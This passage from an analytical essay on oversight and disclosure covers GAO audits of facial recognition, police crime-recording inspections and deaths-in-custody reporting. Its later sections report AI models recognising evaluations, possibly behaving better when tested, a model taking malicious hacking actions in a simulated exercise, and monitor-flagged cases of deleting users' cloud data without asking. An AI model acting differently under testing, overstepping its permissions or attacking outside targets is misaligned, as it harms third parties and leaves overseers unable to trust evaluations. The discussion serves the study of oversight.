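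Purchasing records would not have shown all the facial recognition use, because some agencies had used Clearview AI or a competitor only on a free trial, with no contract. Goodwin (2021), the GAO director responsible, mentions this in a footnote to *Facial Recognition Technology*, her testimony to Congress. An agent could also ask a local force to run the search. Clearview could presumably have counted its federal users' searches, much as Axon could list the AI-written reports that police in Frederick could not find.

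GAO's figures may be too low. Some agencies warned in advance that they could not vouch for their answers about outside systems, so GAO asked about a two-year period instead of five years. The survey also relied on self-reporting, like the AI inventories, but GAO learned more from it because it went back and asked agencies how they knew.

GAO then recommended that the 13 other agencies track the outside systems their staff use, and afterwards assess the risks to privacy and accuracy. GAO publishes what each has done. This was the position in March 2026:

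| Agency | Tracking introduced | Risks assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Inspection Service | October 2021 | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration, criminal investigators | December 2021 | Yes |
| Secret Service | January 2022 | Yes |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | January 2022 | Stopped using outside systems |
| Customs and Border Protection | June 2022 | Yes |
| FBI | August 2022 | Yes |
| Marshals Service | October 2022 | Yes |
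| IRS, criminal investigators | December 2022 | No use since tracking began |
| Capitol Police | June 2023 | Stopped using outside systems |
| Park Police | June 2023 | No plans to use them |
| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | August 2025 | No |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | No | No |
| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | No | No |

In December 2023 the Justice Department issued an interim policy requiring its agencies, including ATF and the DEA, to set up tracking, but work on the final policy then went on hold. ATF never drafted its own policy, and the DEA stopped drafting one. Both told GAO they would return to the subject when the department gave them direction. This is a poor excuse, because the FBI and the Marshals Service, which are also part of the department, introduced tracking in 2022, before the interim policy existed.

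Getting 11 of 13 agencies to follow its recommendations is a good result for an auditor that can't enforce them. Four of them no longer use outside systems. Having to ask permission or fill in a form may have been enough to end casual use, though the Interior Department, which includes the Park Police and the Fish and Wildlife Service, had also recommended a moratorium.

Agencies differ in what they track. Postal inspectors must enter the system's name, the date and the case number each time they use a system. At Diplomatic Security, a senior official reviews each technology and keeps a record of the reviews. GAO closed its recommendation on tracking for Diplomatic Security but is still checking whether the record will include facial recognition systems.

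The published reasons for closing the recommendations are mostly policies, forms and notices to staff, and don't include a new poll of employees. The Capitol Police said its tracking had captured no use of outside systems, but officers may have stopped using them or may not have recorded their use. GAO could find out by asking officers again, since one agency discovered its 1,000 searches through a poll.

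### Listening to the calls

Police in England and Wales long had a similar problem with crime counts, a much older kind of data. National rules govern when a force records a reported crime. In 2013 a serving constable and other witnesses told MPs that forces were manipulating the figures. The UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime statistics in January 2014.

That November the police inspectorate said that forces were failing to record about 19% of the crimes the public reported, or more than 800,000 a year. They had left a third of violent crimes and about a quarter of sexual offences unrecorded.

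Unrecorded crimes can't be found by reading crime records, so the inspectors started with a sample of reports from the public, including recordings of telephone calls. They decided for themselves which reports described a crime, then looked for each crime in the force's records. If a caller said that a neighbour had punched him and the force had recorded no assault, the inspectors did not need to rely on the force's explanation.

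The inspectorate also went back to check crime recording force by force from 2016, and it later made these checks part of its regular inspections. Forces recorded an estimated 80.5% of reported crimes in 2014 and 92.4% by the most recent round of inspections, according to a 2024 review by Britain's statistics regulator.

The case of Greater Manchester Police shows why one inspection isn't enough. Inspectors found an improvement there in 2018, but when they returned in 2020, the force was failing to record about one crime in five, or some 80,000 a year. The chief constable soon left, and the inspectorate placed the force under closer monitoring.

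Inspection probably wasn't the only reason for the national improvement, since losing the quality mark had also embarrassed the police. Better recording also made crime look worse. Police figures for violence rose steeply after 2014, while the national survey of people's experience of crime showed no such rise. Overseers of AI should expect something similar, because when an agency starts to record its tool's mistakes properly, the tool will at first seem to make more of them.

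Inspectors have had less success with what police do after they record a crime. By September 2026 they had rated 13 forces under a new inspection regime and found none of them good at investigating crime. Four were adequate, seven required improvement and two were inadequate, according to Police Professional's *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (2026). The inspectorate saw little evidence of progress since its previous inspection. Investigating a crime takes detectives, whom a force may not have, whereas recording one takes minutes and an inspector can easily check whether it was done.

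### The deaths that states left out

The United States tried to count deaths in custody with a reporting law. The Death in Custody Reporting Act, which Congress renewed in 2014, requires states that receive certain federal grants to report every quarter on each death in jail, in prison or during an arrest. If a state fails to comply, the attorney general can cut its grant by up to 10%.

A Senate subcommittee and GAO compared the Justice Department's data for fiscal year 2021 with public sources, and the subcommittee published the findings in September 2022. The department had missed at least 990 deaths, including 341 prison deaths that states had disclosed on their own websites and 649 arrest-related deaths in a public database. About 70% of the records the department did have lacked at least one required detail. It had not determined which states were complying, so it had no basis for cutting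 any state's grant.

The threat of a penalty may even have made the data worse. For years the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the department, had asked prisons and jails directly about deaths, and nearly all of them replied. But the law lets the bureau collect data only for statistical purposes, not to decide whom to penalise, so the department gave the job to an office that makes grants. That office relies on state agencies, which must get the facts from local police and sheriffs. The agencies often have no power to make local forces report, and the penalty affects those forces only indirectly.

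England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces and one inspectorate, while the United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, most of which do not answer to the federal government. No American inspectorate could visit them all. But the Senate's investigators found hundreds of deaths missing from the records without visiting any agencies, and the department could have made the same comparison every quarter.

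Justice Department statisticians showed that combining news reports with a survey of officials gives a fuller count of arrest-related deaths. For the summer of 2015, they collected deaths from news reports, then surveyed police agencies and medical examiners, which raised the total by about 12%.

### What inspectors found in the face searches

When the Home Office published the NPL's results in December 2025, it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use retrospective facial recognition. Earlier that year, the inspectorate had recommended that police use facial recognition more, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police chiefs already knew of the bias by then, but it is unclear whether anyone had told the inspectors.

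The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March and that 74% returned at least one possible match. This rate is much closer to the 56% in 2024 than to the 14% under the higher threshold, which suggests that forces never returned to that threshold. However, the figures may not cover the same searches.

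The inspectors also found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough checks. Police did not always record their use of the software, so a person could become a suspect with nothing on file to explain why. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

The lack of checks is the most serious of these findings because the Home Office's defence of the software depended on those checks. A spokesperson had told Wilding and Boffey that police would take no further action "without trained officers carefully reviewing results". Someone had to visit forces to find out whether officers did this, because neither the NPL's software tests nor a Home Office briefing to the ICO could have shown it.

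Missing records also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. By November 2025 forces had reported none resulting from searches of the database, according to the NPCC documents, but a force that did not record a search would struggle to trace a mistake back to it. Nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes audits of police forces in Essex and Leicestershire, and urges every force to test routinely for bias. Essex had already paused its live facial recognition cameras because of possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO's full report in August found mixed compliance with data protection law across the forces it had audited, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. *ICO Urges Police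 to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that forces complied less well in retrospective searches than in live use. Live cameras have attracted far more public argument, which may have made forces more careful with them.

None of this has yet led to the software being replaced. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which it expected to be in operation in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, its announcement of 4 November 2026, says that forces will be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year". That is more than two years after police chiefs heard about the bias, so better information alone was not enough to get the software replaced quickly.

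The same announcement promises an independent watchdog, which could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using facial recognition. It also says police technology must undergo independent tests for bias. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The government has not yet put the legislation before Parliament.

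A duty to test would not have helped the ICO in 2024, because the Home Office had already commissioned the tests. The announcement does not mention a duty to send the results to the watchdog promptly, although Webster had urged the Home Office a year earlier to consider how to keep regulators informed of such research. An injunction against one force would also do little about biased software that the Home Office supplies to all forces.

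## When does more reporting fail to inform, and when is ignorance justified?

A duty to send bias tests to a watchdog would help only if someone there had the time and skill to check them. Critics of disclosure also warn that an agency may learn to look good on whatever it has to report, that new rules may scatter authority, and that an AI model may behave differently during testing. Some ignorance is also worth protecting.

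### Reports that nobody can check

The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, while cuts of about 15% to its workforce raised doubts about whether it could keep up. Rost points out that reviewers can assess each device individually, but together the devices strain the agency. Regulators usually respond by ranking cases by risk, and nobody looks at those ranked lowest.

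Regulators are sometimes limited more by a lack of skilled staff than by a lack of time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 40,000 words, which an official could read in an afternoon. It describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting someone's cloud data without asking, 34 times for the new model and 73 times for an older one. As with the fraud tool, someone would have to check a sample of the unflagged tasks to learn what the monitor missed, and a small regulator may have nobody able to do that.

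But an overseer can learn something about reports it never reads. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports and can check 100. It checks the 60 riskiest and picks the other 40 at random from the remaining 940. If ten of those 40 are wrong, it can estimate that about 235 of the 940 are wrong, give or take 125. It still doesn't know which unread reports are wrong, but it knows that its sorting by risk misses many that are.

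Publishing reports also lets outsiders analyze them at no cost to the overseer, as researchers did when they counted overdue drug trials. Outsiders can't do this with the confidential summaries that AI companies send to California. Standard formats matter too, as financial regulators learned when they couldn't search the derivatives data they had collected. An overseer should stop requiring any report that could not change a decision.

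### Managing to the measure

Suppose the ministry tells the invented benefits agency to raise its fraud tool's hit rate from 20% to 40%. The agency could do this by reviewing only the 1,500 claims with the highest scores instead of 5,000. If 600 of those are fraudulent, it meets the target but catches about 31% of all fraud instead of 51%. It also stops payments to 900 honest households instead of 4,000. Ministers might well prefer that trade, but they couldn't tell from the hit rate alone that they had made it.

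In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they are assessed start to work on the metric and neglect its purpose. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI is especially prone to this because developers organise so much of their work around standard tests. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that material from several benchmarks had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so a good score might partly reflect memorisation. Gasser and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. They warn that an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone telling it to.

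The claim that models adapt during an evaluation is overstated. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before testing it, and its score improves only if they train it further. Keeping the questions secret therefore protects the evaluation until they leak.

The remedies that Gasser and colleagues propose are still sensible. They want several measures that constrain one another, evaluators with different incentives, and benchmarks that expire unless someone shows they still measure what they should. The ministry could ask for the hit rate, an estimate of missed fraud from a random sample, and the number of honest households that lost payments. The agency might try to manage all three figures, but it could no longer improve one by making another worse without the ministry noticing.

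Measurements from real use are probably the hardest to game. Volkswagen's software changed how the engine ran only during tests, so exhaust readings from ordinary roads could expose it. AI overseers are weakest at this kind of measurement. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it.

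### Can more rules mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can make an organisation look better governed while it loses control of its AI. New rules spread authority across legal, compliance, ethics and technical teams. Organisations set up committees that have no veto power, and they depend more on suppliers, partly for compliance tools. Each extra approval slows their response when something goes wrong.

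This could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose one manager can switch off the fraud tool on the day she learns it is faulty, but under new rules she would need the agreement of a committee, the lawyers and the supplier, which would take two weeks. The tool stops payments to about 77 honest households a week, so roughly 150 would lose their payments during the delay.

Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. Frimpong presents no new data and calls the paper's six propositions exploratory. The paper cites earlier research that found many AI governance roles were advisory and short of resources, but this research doesn't show that regulation weakened them. Organisations with complicated, high-stakes AI may attract more rules and also have less control, even if the rules help. The argument about suppliers is largely about outsourcing, which agencies do anyway. One proposition is nearly true by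 definition, since it predicts that organisations which add formal governance without concentrating authority will have plenty of governance and little control.

A proper test would measure control directly. Researchers could time how long banks take to switch off a faulty model, then compare banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, since the new US guidance on models applies mainly to banks above that size.

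In one counterexample, most of the agencies that Congress's auditor asked to track outside facial recognition systems did so, and some no longer use those systems. But that was one simple duty, and dozens of overlapping ones might have a different result.

Frimpong does not oppose regulation, and recommends giving governance staff the power to halt a system and writing audit rights into contracts. A regulator could require both measures. It could also require each agency to name one person who can switch a tool off, and ask that person to do so during an inspection.

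### Models that recognise a test

Rost's argument that disclosure stops working for the most capable models is harder to answer. A court can order a company to open its files on a simple sentencing tool hidden behind a trade secret, and an expert can then judge the tool. Rost thinks this no longer works once the system itself responds to being examined. The argument rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, which Rost admits can't separate the effect of capable models from that of weak institutions. For instance, voluntary promises by AI companies cover the most capable models and are also the weakest form of oversight in the sample.

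Recent models can recognise many tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

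*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" if models behave better when they notice a test. Noticing a test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to plant harmful code in a software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, it did so in two of 500. The model often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. If it attacked only because it believed that nobody could be hurt, the exercise overstated the danger.

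The more test runs a model recognises as tests, the less a good result shows. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs. At face value, that rules out a misbehaviour rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the model recognised 400 of the runs as tests and the tester discards them, the other 600 still rule out a rate above 0.5%, provided they resemble real use. If it recognised 990, the remaining ten rule out only rates above 26%.

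Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it could do so without mentioning them. Apollo also had only three days for testing. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

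Testers have responded by making tests more like ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took tasks that the institute's staff had given to an AI coding assistant and reran them in a simulation. The models did little better than chance at telling a real session from a simulated one when shown both, and the best was right 62% of the time. They still found it easier to recognise a simulation when the scenario gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, because models probably don't do such high-stakes work in real life yet and so have reason to be suspicious of it.

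Rost's objection is serious for tests of whether a model would do something rare and dangerous, but it hardly applies to the simpler facts that overseers often lack, such as which agencies bought a model or how many people lost their benefits. Rost also accepts that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the model works.

### When not knowing is defensible

These replies all assume that an overseer is better off knowing. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel dispute this as a general rule. In the Max Planck Society interview *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, they explain why going without information should sometimes be compulsory and why people should learn to do it. They define deliberate ignorance as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information".

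That definition comes from *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, a chapter by Teichman, Talley and colleagues in a book edited by Hertwig and Engel. One of its examples is privacy. People will give their fingerprints to get a passport, but might refuse if every government office could use them. A law can therefore close the data to other ministries, so that most of the government stays ignorant of information that one part of it holds.

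National security can also justify secrecy, since details of military plans would greatly help a hostile state but are of little use to most citizens. This secrecy need not be total or permanent. Teichman and colleagues suggest that officials can record private deliberations, let internal monitors such as legal advisers or state auditors see the records, and publish them later.

Blinding protects a decision from bias, as when a journal's editor hides an author's name from reviewers. But removing race from an AI system's data can hide the system's failures on a minority group, as an example from Teichman and colleagues shows. In a population that is 90% one race and 10% another, one program is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller. A second program is right about 85% of each group. A developer who can't see race will compare 90% accuracy with 85%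 and choose the first. The person who audits the tool therefore needs to know claimants' race, even though a caseworker who uses it may not.

### Keeping a threat credible

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) gives a less obvious reason for a principal, who gives the orders, not to monitor an agent, who carries them out. It shows that easier access to information about the agent's performance can make the principal's threats less believable and so weaken the agent's incentives.

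In a simplified example, a ministry warns a supplier that it will lose its contract, worth £4 million to it, if it misses a deadline. The supplier can raise its chance of finishing on time from 50% to 90% by spending an extra £1 million. If the ministry sees only whether the work arrived on time, it will take a missed deadline as a sign of incompetence and replace the supplier. The extra effort therefore gains the supplier 40% of £4 million, or £1.6 million, on average, which is more than the £1 million it costs.

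Now suppose the ministry can cheaply inspect the supplier and finds that it is competent. Replacing a competent supplier is expensive, so after a missed deadline the ministry will want to keep it. The supplier expects this and saves its £1 million. The ministry would have done better to commit in advance to not inspecting. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information can give an agent more reason to reveal what it privately knows.

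The ministry in this example can observe competence but not effort. If it could see how hard the supplier worked, it could punish laziness directly and would have no reason to stay ignorant. The example also involves only the ministry and the supplier. If the late product is a fraud tool that cuts off honest families, somebody has to examine its effects. The ministry can refuse to hear excuses about deadlines while the national auditor checks what the tool does to claimants.

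### Telling it apart from self-serving ignorance

Officials who would rather not know can use any of these justifications. Teichman and colleagues deliberately leave open when ignorance is desirable, but their examples suggest asking who chose it, whom it harms, and whether anyone else is allowed to know.

| Case | Who chose it | Who bears the cost | Who else may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers don't see an author's name | The journal | Readers, if the name would have revealed a problem | The editor |
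| Other ministries can't use passport fingerprints | The legislature | Those ministries, and sometimes the public | The passport office |
| A ministry won't hear why a supplier was late | The ministry, in a contract the supplier signed | A competent supplier that was unlucky | The national auditor |
| A fertility clinic deletes a sperm donor's name | The donor and the clinic | The child | Nobody |
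| An agency never audits its fraud tool | Its managers | Claimants it wrongly flags | Nobody, unless an auditor steps in |

In Germany, sperm donors and clinics used to be able to agree on anonymity, although the child had no say and might never learn who the father was. The law now requires clinics to send donors' details to a register, which keeps them for 110 years and gives the children access. A donor can ask the children not to contact him, but he can't stop them from finding out who he is.

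Motive is a less reliable guide to whether ignorance is justified, because an investigator may never establish why a company arranged itself as it did. She can usually find out who was hurt and whether anyone independent was able to investigate. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, for example, BP had 75 direct subsidiaries and another 171 below those. Such a structure can limit liability by keeping damaging knowledge in separate companies, but tax rules and foreign laws are ordinary reasons for having one.

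Whether ignorance is justified sometimes depends on who chose it. Teichman and colleagues discuss governments that hide the price they put on a human life in safety decisions, or that build roads on the Sabbath without drawing religious citizens' attention to it. They see some value in this because it avoids distress and political friction. But citizens can't object to what they don't know about, so the case for the secrecy is weak unless they or their representatives agreed to the general practice beforehand. British ministers' distance from the Post Office was also unjustified because it harmed subpostmasters, who could not inspect the software themselves.

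Permission to see information is of little use to an overseer who lacks the means to understand it. If a defence ministry gave an auditor clearance to read its classified AI records but no technical staff to help her interpret them, she would still be unable to find out what she needed to know.
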